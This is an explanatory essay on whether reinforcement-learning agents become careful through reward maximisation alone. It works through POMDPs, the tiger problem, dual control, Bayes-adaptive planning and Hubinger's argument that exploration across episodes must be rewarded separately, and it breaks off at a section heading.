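# Whether reinforcement-learning agents become careful on their own, and when exploration must be rewarded

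## What the question means and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward, after each action. A training procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Engineers use the method for robots, game-playing programs and self-driving cars. An agent that learns in the physical world can do damage through its mistakes, and machine-learning researchers call the task of preventing this *safe exploration*. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives two examples of what nobody wants an agent to try: driving a mobile robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss.

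An agent that sees only part of its situation (roughly, an agent in a POMDP) often earns more reward by looking before it acts, so pursuing reward alone might make it careful. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, considered this possibility in *Exploring safe exploration* (evhub, 2020), posted on the Alignment Forum on 6 January 2020. He was responding to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks and called for algorithms that are "safe even while learning", like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Hubinger asked why this would not happen naturally: "shouldn't an agent in a POMDP always want to be careful?" His answer was "not quite". An agent will explore on its own when that earns more reward within its current run, but by default it will not explore for the sake of later runs, so designers have to reward that separately.

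### A robot at a blind corner

A delivery robot in an office building comes to a corner it cannot see round, and someone may be walking towards it on the other side. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and whether someone is behind the wall. The *observation* is what the sensors supply, here a camera picture that stops at the wall and looks the same whether or not someone is behind it. The robot therefore needs a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in, given everything it has observed and done so far.

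Suppose there is a person behind the corner one time in ten. A microphone detects footsteps 80% of the time when somebody is coming and, because of echoes, 10% of the time when nobody is. If the robot hears footsteps, its belief that the way is blocked rises from 10% to about 47% (a probability of 0.08 for real footsteps against 0.09 for a false alarm). If it hears nothing, the belief drops to about 2%. An empty corridor is the most likely state in both cases, but the robot should act differently at 47% than at 2%. A belief therefore has to hold the probabilities themselves, not just the most likely state.

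Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, worked with much the same robot. Their framework is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and it has six parts:

- the possible states of the world
- the actions open to the agent
- a rule for how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action
- the expected reward for each action in each state
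- the possible observations
- a rule for how likely each observation is, given the action and the state it led to

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. If the agent could observe the state directly, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it has to act on its belief about the state. If it computes that belief correctly, knowing more about its past would not help it earn more reward.

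Moving is enough to change an agent's belief about where it is. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands in one of four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike but different from it. The agent starts with equal probabilities on the three ordinary squares. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 10% on the first square and 45% each on the second and fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, it can infer that it is probably in the fourth square, which now has 74%.

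A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from its belief or, in many modern systems, from the stream of observations itself, which a neural network with some memory takes in. One run from start to end is an *episode*. The robot leaves the mail room, and the episode ends when it delivers the parcel, hits someone or runs out of time. Then everything resets. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

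G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, n is the number of steps, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 10 points counts for 6.6 at the fifth step and 5.9 at the sixth, so delaying it by pausing to look lowers the return even if the pause itself carries no penalty. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Tasks without a natural end need a γ below 1 to keep the sum finite, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting is then equivalent to assuming that the run stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. Standard training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes, weighted by their probability.

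### The policy and the learning algorithm

The 1998 paper describes a planning method, which assumes a complete and correct model of how the world works and computes the best policy from it. The robot may not know where it is, but the model already covers what happens when it hits a wall. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without such a model. Instead, it relies on a *learning algorithm*, a procedure outside the policy that changes the policy based on the rewards the policy has earned.

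"The agent" can mean the learner during training or the trained policy, and one can be careful when the other is not. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of the same driving model behind a car that slows to a stop. One version had trained by self-play, in a simulator where the other cars were also learning to drive. It anticipated the braking, slowed down and, once the car in front had stopped, planned a safe path round it. The other version had learned by copying examples of driving, and it failed. The paper attributes this to the rare, dangerous moments before a stop, which hardly appear in the examples but which the policy has to deal with in self-play. The self-play policy is careful in that scene, but it need not have been careful during training. It may have crashed thousands of times in the simulator, and may well have learned to brake in good time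 from those crashes.

The start of training is the clearest case. OpenAI describes a factory robot arm that at first moves at random, because it hasn't yet learned what to do, and could hit someone working next to it. MIT Technology Review's *The technique that taught AI to play Go still can't teach a car to drive* says the method requires a machine to make mistakes as it improves, which is fine in a board game but could be fatal on a road. Researchers therefore have the car make its early mistakes in a digital replica of the world, where the learning process is just as careless but nobody gets hurt.

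Conversely, if a supervisor with a brake pedal rides in a real car throughout training, training may pass without a crash. The learned policy may still drive badly once the supervisor leaves, because it never had to do the braking.

### What "careful" can mean

In the corner example, suppose a delivery is worth 10 points and a collision −50, with no discounting. The robot can roll on. It can take another corridor, which is always empty but takes longer, which deducts 4 points. Or it can stop and edge forward to look, for a 1-point penalty, and take the other corridor only if somebody is there.

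| Choice | Way clear (90%) | Person there (10%) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll on | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Take the other corridor | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Look, then decide | 9 | 5 | 8.6 |

The robot does better if it looks first. It would average 9.6 points with a free look, compared with at most 6 without one. The difference of 3.6 is the *value of information*, the rise in expected reward from deciding after an observation rather than before it. A look that deducts 1 point therefore still leaves the robot 2.6 points better off on average.

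The table shows two kinds of care. Stopping to look is *information-gathering*, which means finding out before committing. Taking the other corridor is *hazard avoidance*, which means keeping away from actions that may do serious harm. A robot can take the other corridor without knowing what is behind the corner. People call both "careful" because the two often go together, but they conflict when the way to find something out is itself dangerous. A POMDP has no separate categories for actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves forward, crashes, and learns from the crash that it is in a dead end.

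The two can also diverge because of the reward. If a collision in the example carried no penalty beyond the undelivered parcel, rolling on would average 9 points and looking first would still average 8.6. The reward-maximising robot would stop looking, although the person behind the corner could be hurt just as easily. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay enough, driving recklessly can earn more. A policy can also avoid one hazard and ignore another. The driving policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which trained on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu without any human driving data, negotiated intersections without collisions but disregarded stop signs.

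*Risk aversion*, the willingness to accept a lower average for a smaller spread, differs from both senses of "careful". The robot that looks first need not be risk-averse. It seeks the highest average and accepts 9 points on most days and 5 on some. A strongly risk-averse robot might always take the other corridor for a guaranteed 6. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average, so any care it produces must come from care being better on average.

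### Exploration within an episode and across episodes

*Exploration* means trying things in order to learn from them, and here too we need to distinguish the policy from the learning algorithm. Hubinger took his terms for this from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who drew the distinction in a comment on one of Hubinger's earlier posts. Shah imagined an agent that trains on many different environments, which we can picture as office buildings.

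In *within-episode exploration*, the policy gathers information about which building it is in, so that it can choose a suitable route and benefit within the same episode. In *across-episode exploration*, the learning algorithm collects episodes that visit different parts of the environment over the course of training, to find where the reward is and improve later episodes.

Exploration within an episode differs from exploration across training in when the benefit arrives. A robot that edges up to the corner to look is exploring within the episode, because what it sees a moment later decides its route and its return. A robot early in training may have a policy of always rolling on, which earns an average of 4 points. It cannot learn from those runs that looking first would bring 8.6. To find out, it has to stop and look in some episode, which its current policy never does. In *ε-greedy* exploration,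 a common but crude solution, the algorithm replaces the policy's choice with a random action at each step with some small probability, ε (epsilon). Designers may also add an *exploration bonus*, which is extra reward for novelty, surprise or varied behaviour.

A random swerve happens within one episode, but it counts as across-episode exploration because it often makes that episode go worse, and the gain comes only after the learning algorithm has changed the policy. Shah's point about such devices was that a human-designed algorithm does the exploring, without the agent weighing what it might learn from the swerve.

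Exploration within an episode and exploration across episodes can each be dangerous or harmless. Within a single episode, a robot might ram a door open to find out whether anyone is behind it, while a random swerve in an empty hall, made to improve later episodes, wastes only a second. Hubinger nevertheless reads research on safe exploration as mainly an attempt to make across-episode exploration less harmful. The problem is most pressing when agents learn in the real world, because getting more data about car crashes may then require crashing an actual car.

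Other writers use similar terms differently. *When should agents explore?* (2021) classifies exploration by how long an agent stays in an exploring mode, and calls it "intra-episodic" when it lasts several steps but less than an episode. Exploration of that length might serve the current run or only later ones, so it could be either of the two kinds Shah distinguishes.

### Three views

There are three competing answers to Hubinger's question. The first is that care follows from maximising reward. If the agent's problem includes its own uncertainty and how bad harm would be, the best policy will be a careful one. Hubinger's own view is that this works within an episode, but that exploration across episodes needs a separate incentive. The third view is that trial and error cannot be safe where mistakes can't be undone, so knowledge of the dangers has to come from outside the agent. Introducing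 *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, Michael Cohen said "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it," and argued that a person or some other trusted entity should explore instead. These views disagree on four points: whether the reward used in training includes the benefit of looking first; whether training finds the careful policy when that policy is the best one; whether care learned on familiar dangers extends to unfamiliar ones, and to an agent that has learned the wrong goal; and how much harm the agent does while learning, and what reduces it.

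## The view that care follows from maximising reward

The robot at the corner gained 2.6 points on average by looking first, but a bigger penalty for looking or a smaller one for collisions could have reversed the result. Decision theory gives a more general reason to expect care. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises its expected utility never does worse, on average, by making a free observation before it acts. *Utility* measures how much the agent values an outcome, and for a reinforcement-learning agent it is the return.

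### Good's theorem

The robot's microphone can illustrate the proof. Suppose the robot can only roll on or take the other corridor, with the same payoffs and the same chance of meeting somebody as before. The table splits each option's expected return between occasions when the microphone picks up footsteps and occasions when it doesn't. Each entry is already weighted by probability, so a row adds up to the expected return of always choosing that option.

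| Choice | Footsteps heard (17%) | Nothing heard (83%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll on | −3.1 | 7.1 | 4 |
| Take the other corridor | 1.02 | 4.98 | 6 |
| Better choice in each column | 1.02 | 7.1 | 8.12 |

A robot without the microphone has to pick one row for every column, and the better row gives it 6 points. A robot with the microphone can pick the better entry in each column, which gives it 8.12. So the microphone is worth 2.12 points, even though more than half of its alarms are false. Choosing column by column can never give a lower total than choosing one row, because the best entry in a column is at least as large as any other entry in it.

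Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof in general form. Write h for a possible state of the world, e for a possible result of the observation and a for an action. P(h,e) is the probability that the state is h and the result is e, and u(a,h) is the utility of taking action a in state h. Then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h,e) u(a,h) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h,e) u(a,h)

The left side is the expected utility of observing first and then choosing the best action for the result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing without observing. They are equal only if one action is best whatever the result, so observing could not improve the decision.

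Good wrote his three-page note to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

The theorem sounds like a platitude ("look before you leap, if looking is free"), but Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that it isn't one. Good's proof relies on several assumptions:

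- Looking uses up nothing the agent values, including time and opportunities.
- Looking does not change the facts on which the success of its actions depends.
- The observation has a set of possible results that exclude one another, and the agent learns which of them occurred.
- The agent updates its probabilities on that result by the ordinary rules of probability.
- It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and knows beforehand that it will.

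Ahmed and Salow's first counterexample drops the assumption that the agent learns exactly which result occurred. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand has sixty possible positions, and she can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three numbers are even. If it is at 52, two of the three candidates are odd. She can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or on "even" that returns a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she thinks each has a 50% chance and buys neither. After looking, she thinks the wrong one has a 67% chance, buys it and loses her 60 cents, so she would do better not to look.

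Their second counterexample drops the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays $5 million with 10% probability, $1 million with 89% and nothing with 1%. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose they can first find out whether the draw has fallen in the 11% of cases where their choice matters. If it has, both problems become the same choice, between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Either option contradicts their earlier preference in one of the two problems, which gives them a reason to avoid free information in that problem. *Can free evidence be bad?* reports a similar failure for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

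Neither problem weakens the case for careful reinforcement-learning agents much, at least in the standard setting. An agent in a POMDP knows which observation it received, and standard training aims at the highest average return. A designer who replaces the average with a risk-averse objective can no longer rely on Good's proof. The assumption that looking is free fails most often, because looking takes a robot time, energy or both. Whether the robot should look, and for how long, then depends on a calculation.

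### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues introduced a small example of that calculation called the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger deducts 100. The agent can also listen, which deducts 1 point and reveals which side the tiger is on, correctly 85% of the time. Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, the task ends when the agent opens a door, and rewards are not discounted.

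Opening a door at once gives the agent an even chance of +10 or −100, so it is worth −45. If the agent listens, each sound multiplies the odds in favour of the side it came from by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. A sound from the left and a sound from the right cancel out. All that matters is the *lead*, the number of extra times the agent has heard the tiger on one side rather than the other. If it waits for a lead of k and then opens the opposite door, its chance of meeting the tiger is

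w = 1 / (1 + 5.67ᵏ)

To find the best k, we also need the average number of times the agent will listen, N. Each sound moves the lead one step towards the true side with probability 0.85 and one step away with probability 0.15, an average of 0.7 steps towards the truth. When the agent stops, it has a lead of k on the true side with probability 1 − w and on the wrong side with probability w, which averages k(1 − 2w) steps towards the truth. So N = k(1 − 2w)/0.7. A correct door is worth 10, and a mistake makes the outcome 110 points worse, so the whole policy is worth

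V = 10 − 110w − N

| Lead before opening | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of listens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.70 | 4.19 |

The best policy is to keep listening until the lead reaches three, then open the door. Opening is then worth 9.40 on average. Even perfect knowledge of the tiger's position would add only 0.60, which is less than the 1 point lost by listening again. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68, while listening until the lead reaches three is worth 7.84.

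Each listen earns a reward of −1, but the agent listens about four times because the information improves its final choice enough to outweigh the penalty. Maximising the task's own reward therefore leads it both to gather information and to avoid the hazard, without any added reward for curiosity or caution.

In Kaelbling and colleagues' own version, the tiger is placed at random again after each opening and the agent carries on, with later rewards discounted. The best policy waits for a lead of only two. Listening in this version also delays the next chance to earn 10 points, so the right amount of care depends on what else the agent could be doing. Even without discounting, an agent that waits for a lead of two earns about 1.08 points per step in the long run, against 0.98 for an agent that waits for three.

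It also depends on how reliable the information is. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the chance of hearing correctly from 85% to 65%, the best policy in their version needed a lead of five.

### Looking ahead

The tiger agent listens because it is planning for a door it will open several steps later. An agent that considers only its next reward has no use for information, which can only improve later choices. Short-sighted agents can still appear careful, but small changes to the Tiger problem reveal how they differ from agents that plan ahead.

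With the original numbers, a short-sighted agent compares −1 for listening with an expected −45 for opening a door, so it listens. It keeps listening until opening a door has a better expected reward than −1, which happens once it is more than 90% sure of the tiger's position. It reaches that point when it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. Opening a door then earns it 3.99 overall, not far below the best possible 5.16. The agent gathers information without attaching any value to it, because until then listening has the best immediate expected reward.

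If the penalty for meeting the tiger falls from 100 points to 8, opening a door at once is worth +1 on average, while listening is still worth −1. The short-sighted agent therefore opens a door immediately and meets the tiger half the time. An agent that plans ahead listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. It meets the tiger 3% of the time and earns an average of 6.77 points.

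In the final case, the penalty is again 100 points, and the agent has an added "wait" action with no reward and no effect. The short-sighted agent compares −45, −1 and 0, and waits. Because waiting changes nothing, it waits at every later step too. It avoids every hazard, but it learns nothing and earns nothing. The planner never uses the "wait" action. It listens as before and earns 5.16.

Waiting is sometimes the best choice. If the agent's hearing were right only 65% of the time, no amount of listening would be worthwhile in this version, and the planner would also wait for ever. The difference is that the planner would have compared waiting with everything it could do after listening.

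### Controllers that probe

Control engineers faced the same problem decades before modern reinforcement learning, in machines that must steer a system while still learning how it responds. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this combined task *dual control*. In a lecture on his idea in *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström write, "Control should be directing as well as investigating!"

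The simplest case has one unknown number. A controller chooses an input u, and the system produces an output y = bu + noise. The controller wants y to equal a target r, but it is unsure of b, the strength of the system's response. Its belief about b has mean m and variance P, where the variance measures how uncertain the belief is. If the controller cares only about the next output, it minimises the expected squared error:

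E[(bu + noise − r)²] = (mu − r)² + Pu² + noise variance

The term Pu² appears because an error in the estimate of b matters more when the input is large. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = mr / (m² + P)

A controller that was certain of b would choose r/m. Uncertainty makes the input smaller, and so engineers call this a *cautious controller*.

Suppose the target is 1, the estimate of b is 0.5, and the uncertainty P and the noise variance are both 1. The certain controller would choose an input of 2, and the cautious one chooses 0.4. Such a small input has little effect on the output, so the cautious controller observes mostly noise, and its uncertainty drops only from 1 to 0.86. An input of 2 would have reduced it to 0.2.

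The cautious controller still learns slowly if b is constant, but it can stop learning if b drifts. If the drift adds 0.3 to the uncertainty between steps, the uncertainty rises to 1.16, which is higher than when the controller started, so the next input is smaller still and reveals even less. As long as the estimate of b stays near 0.5, the uncertainty keeps growing and the input shrinks towards zero. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark, calls this the *turn-off phenomenon*. The slides recommend cautious controllers for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but not for time-varying systems in general.

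The turned-off controller resembles the tiger agent that waits for ever. It is careful in that it avoids large errors, but its caution prevents it from learning enough to do better. The remedy is *probing*, or choosing an input partly for what it will reveal. In the example, an input of 1 would halve the uncertainty but raise the expected squared error at this step from 0.8 to 1.25, excluding noise the controller can't affect. A controller that minimises the sum of its errors over many steps may still choose that input, because better control later can make up for the loss, but one with a one-step horizon never will, because it minimises only the current error.

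Maximising reward leads an agent to gather information only if the sum of rewards extends far enough into the future to include the benefit of that information. A short horizon can make the agent reckless, as with the 8-point tiger, or paralysed.

### When the environment itself is unknown

So far each agent has known the rules of its problem. The tiger agent, for example, knew how reliable its hearing was and what each door was worth. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to discover such things. The standard way to apply the theory to this case is to treat the rules as part of the hidden state. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment it might be in, and updates it with experience.

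*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a recent statement of this approach, known as the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. In an ordinary decision process, the state might be the robot's position. The Bayes-adaptive version adds everything the robot has observed and done so far, and the rewards it has received. An action therefore changes the state both by moving the robot and by adding to what it knows. The reward for an action is its average reward across the environments that are still possible, weighted by their current probabilities.

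A learning algorithm is then a kind of policy. It takes in the position and the history and selects an action, an idea that Lidayan and colleagues take from Michael Duff's work of 2002. Its score is the reward it expects to collect while it is still learning, averaged over the prior:

J = E_M [ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], with the environment M drawn from the prior

An algorithm that achieves the highest possible J is *Bayes-optimal*. Lidayan and colleagues write that it must "plan through its own learning".

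Suppose the delivery robot starts work in a new building. It knows a route that earns 6 points per delivery. It also sees an unfamiliar door, which in 30% of buildings leads to a shortcut that earns 9 points per delivery. In the other 70% it leads to a dead end, and the delivery earns only 2. Trying the door earns 4.1 points on average, so a robot with a single delivery to make should keep to the route it knows. A robot with more deliveries ahead can use what it finds. If there is a shortcut, it earns 9 on every later delivery, and if there isn't, it goes back to earning 6, for an average of 6.9. Compared with keeping to the known route, trying the door loses an average of 1.9 points on the first delivery and gains 0.9 on each later one. The Bayes-optimal robot therefore tries the door if it has at least four deliveries to make.

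Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better. If future meals matter enough, the caterpillar should check the bush, because it can stay there if it finds food and return to the weed for good if it doesn't. Otherwise, it should eat where it is.

The framework also separates the two senses of "careful". Lidayan and colleagues split the value of the agent's situation into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what its physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing since the start. The edge of an icy cliff has a low value of opportunity if falling is always likely there, and keeping away from it is hazard avoidance. The rest is the *value of information*, which is how much more return the agent expects from that position under its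 current beliefs than under its initial ones. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value of information, because it leaves a smaller area to search. Watching television may give the agent a lot of information, but that information has zero value if none of it helps the agent get more reward.

The strongest version of this view covers the learning algorithm as well as the trained policy. A series of training episodes can count as one long decision process, with the episode number as part of the state. Trying something in one episode to do better in the next is then no different from listening at a door to choose the next step better. A learner that maximised reward over all of its training would explore and take care without any special incentive.

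Lidayan and colleagues write that commonly used reinforcement-learning algorithms don't inherently account for the value of information, which is why designers add exploration bonuses, some of which leave the best policy unchanged. The theory describes what an ideal reward-maximiser would do, and a real training procedure may be far from ideal.

### How far care goes

Even an ideal agent is only as careful as its reward and prior give it reason to be. The Tiger problem shows how much its care depends on the reward. The table gives the best policy for four penalties, with everything else unchanged.

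| Penalty for meeting the tiger | Best lead before opening | Chance of meeting the tiger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15% |
| 8 | 2 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.10% |

An agent with no penalty for meeting the tiger still listens once, because listening improves its chance of getting the 10 points behind the other door. It meets the tiger about 27 times as often as the agent with the 100-point penalty. As at the blind corner, the agent takes no extra care to avoid harm that the reward leaves out. A larger penalty makes the agent more careful, but the chance of meeting the tiger never reaches zero, because at some point another listen deducts more points than it saves.

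A wrong prior can do as much damage. Suppose the agent begins 99.5% sure that the tiger is on the left. Its expected loss from a mistake is 110 × 0.005, or 0.55 points, which is less than the 1 point it would lose by listening. So it opens the right-hand door at once, which is optimal given its prior. If the tiger is actually behind each door half the time, the agent averages −45, the same as it would get by guessing. A Bayes-optimal agent takes precautions against dangers it thinks possible, but it has no reason to look for a danger to which its prior gives almost no weight.

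Defenders of the Bayes-adaptive approach also accept that optimal exploration can leave the agent ignorant. Lidayan and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal learner explores only when it expects to gain from exploring, so it may never find the best policy for the environment it is in. The caterpillar that cares mostly about its next meal stays on the weed even in the one case in ten where the bush is better. Staying is sensible given what the caterpillar knows, but an observer who knew the bush was better would call it a mistake.

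### Mice and an unfamiliar object

Animals face a version of this problem whenever they meet something new, which may be food or a danger. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (eLife), Shen and colleagues tested how well a Bayes-adaptive model could describe the behaviour of 26 mice. The data came from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues, who put a new object into an arena the mice already knew and left them free to approach it.

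All the mice were cautious at first. They approached with their noses towards the object and their tails behind them, which the researchers associate with assessing risk. Twelve "brave" mice later switched to a more confident approach, in which they sometimes exposed their tails to the object, and eventually spent less time near it. Five "intermediate" mice also switched but did not then lose interest. Nine "timid" mice never became confident, although they kept coming back.

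In the model, a mouse chooses between staying in a safe nest, approaching an object cautiously and approaching it confidently. A confident approach yields more information, but the mouse is more likely to die if a predator detects it. The mouse believes the danger of detection rises the longer it stays near the object and resets when it returns to the nest, so it makes repeated short visits. After each visit without an attack, it lowers its estimate of the danger.

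The model needed three components to match the behaviour, the first of which was a prior about the hazard. In the fitted model, brave mice begin with a low, flexible estimate of the danger. They soon stay longer, and after ten visits they believe there is almost no danger. Timid mice begin with a high estimate that hardly moves. They keep their visits short, which, as with the cautious controller, keeps them from discovering that they could safely do more. After ten visits they have learned very little, although the arena contains no predator.

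Shen and colleagues also needed explicit risk sensitivity. Instead of maximising the average of all outcomes, their modelled mouse can maximise *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total. If the robot at the blind corner considered only the worst tenth, rolling on would score −50, looking first 5 and taking the other corridor 6, so it would take the other corridor without looking.

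The third ingredient was an *intrinsic reward* for exploring the object, in effect an exploration bonus. In the model, this reward is why the mice approach the object at all.

The study therefore gives the first view only partial support. A planner that reasons about its own learning can reproduce careful approach, including large differences between individuals. But the researchers had to supply the expectation of danger and the urge to explore, and they went beyond expected reward to describe the mice's attitude to risk. They also fitted the model to averages over broad phases of behaviour, so a good fit does not show that mice do this calculation. Finally, they could not tell whether a timid mouse expects more danger than a brave one (the hazard prior) or expects the same danger and gives it more weight (risk sensitivity).

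### The difficulty of computing the best policy

The last limit is the amount of computation that exact planning requires. A plan for the Tiger problem has to specify what to do after every possible series of sounds. In the version that continues after the agent opens a door, with three actions and two possible sounds, there are 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Methods such as the one Kaelbling and colleagues developed save work by discarding plans that could never be best, but exact planning is still impractical for many problems with only a few states, actions and observations.

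Uncertainty about the environment makes the optimal behaviour even harder to compute. Cai, Liao and Carin, in *Learning to Explore and Exploit in POMDPs*, point out that if the agent treats the unknown rules of a partially observable environment as part of the hidden state, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, observes that the optimal solution in dual control is also numerically demanding, though fairly straightforward to characterise. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, had to deal with numerical problems even in a system with a single unknown constant.

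The resulting policy can be much simpler than the search for it. The best tiger agent doesn't need to calculate probabilities while it acts. It only has to track how many more times it has heard the tiger behind one door than behind the other, and open the other door when the difference reaches three. A neural network with a little memory could do the same, so an agent might learn careful behaviour by trial and error without planning for it. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds such policies.

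Control engineers who could not compute the optimal controller looked for ways to reproduce some of its probing with less computation. One method, described in *Adaptive dual control* (2002), adds a term for the quality of the controller's estimates to the loss, the quantity the controller tries to minimise. The term has to depend on the input the controller is about to choose, so that a more informative input lowers the loss immediately. Even a short-sighted controller then has a reason to probe, because the designer has rewarded information directly instead of relying on the controller to predict its later benefits.

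## The view that exploration across episodes must be rewarded separately

Hubinger argues that standard reinforcement learning needs an addition much like the extra term control engineers use, because its objective counts only the reward within an episode.

### Why the return leaves out later benefits

Hubinger gives this conclusion in a single sentence. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and it adds up that return over one episode.
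2. Suppose an action in episode k reveals a fact that is useful only from episode k + 1 onwards. Revealing it adds nothing to the return of episode k, and often lowers it, because the action takes time or means giving up a sure reward.
3. After the episode, the learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to a high return. It therefore does not favour the action that revealed the fact, and may make it rarer.
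4. Designers who want such discoveries have to add something, either to the reward or to the way the algorithm picks actions.

Suppose the delivery robot stops on its usual route to open a door it has never used. Behind the door is a shortcut to the loading bay, but today's parcel is for the third floor, and the stop lowers the return from 6 points to 5. An algorithm that learns only from returns will make the robot less likely to open the door, although the shortcut would help with many later deliveries. Some algorithms store past experience and learn from it again, so they might learn the shortcut from this run, but they still give the robot no credit for opening the door.

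Lidayan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on episodes. They model common learning algorithms as *certainty-equivalent*, meaning that at each step the algorithm picks the fixed policy that looks best on its current estimates, as if it would never learn anything more. In their caterpillar example, the weed yields 21 points per step, which is worth 420 in total with γ = 0.95. Moving to the bush deducts 5 points, and the bush has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 150 per step and otherwise yields nothing, so moving there for good is worth 280. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar compares 420 with 280 and stays on the weed. It doesn't consider checking the bush and coming back if it is empty, a plan worth 600, because that plan depends on what the caterpillar will have learned by then. The model is a simplification, since real training adjusts a policy in small steps and does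 not find the best one each time.

Hubinger allows for an exception when an agent is aware of its own training. He thinks such an agent would have a reason to explore for the sake of later episodes, but he calls the question tricky and leaves it open.

### Two buttons

In a smaller, numerical example, an agent presses one of two buttons in each episode. It knows that the first gives 1 point. It has never tried the second, which either always gives 3 points, with probability 0.2, or always gives nothing.

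Over one episode, the untried button is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, compared with 1 point for the known button. An agent that maximises the return of a single episode presses the known button and learns nothing about the untried one, so it faces the same comparison in the next episode and never tries the other button.

Over N episodes, the agent can try the unknown button once and then keep to the better of the two. The first episode is worth 0.6 points, and each later one is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Compared with pressing the known button every time, the agent gains

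0.6 + 1.4(N − 1) − N = 0.4N − 0.8

This is positive when N is greater than 2. A designer can get the one-episode agent to do the same by adding a bonus to its reward for the first press of an untried button. The agent then compares 0.6 plus the bonus with 1, and tries the button if the bonus is above 0.4.

Now suppose the untried button may also destroy the agent for good, with probability d, which comes out of the 0.8 chance of getting nothing. The first episode is still worth 0.6. Each later episode is worth 1.4 − d, because a destroyed agent can no longer earn its 1 point from the known button. The gain from trying becomes

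N(0.4 − d) − 0.8 + d

| Chance of destruction | Known button for 100 episodes | Try the other, then keep the better | Gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 139.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 129.3 | 29.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 89.7 | −10.3 |

Trying the button is worthwhile at d = 0.1 if there are at least three episodes, but it is never worthwhile at d = 0.5. A bonus of 0.5 makes the one-episode agent press the button in both cases, because 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1. Telling the agent the value of d would not help, since destruction lowers only the returns of later episodes, which its objective leaves out.

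For the one-episode agent to choose correctly, the bonus would have to equal the expected change in all later rewards, (N − 1)(0.4 − d). Over 100 episodes, that is 29.7 points at d = 0.1. At d = 0.5 it is −9.9, so the designer should penalize the agent for pressing the button. But a designer can't work out the right bonus without knowing roughly how dangerous the button is. Hubinger had a related worry that, because designers have to create the incentive to explore across episodes, they might well get it wrong.

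### Random actions

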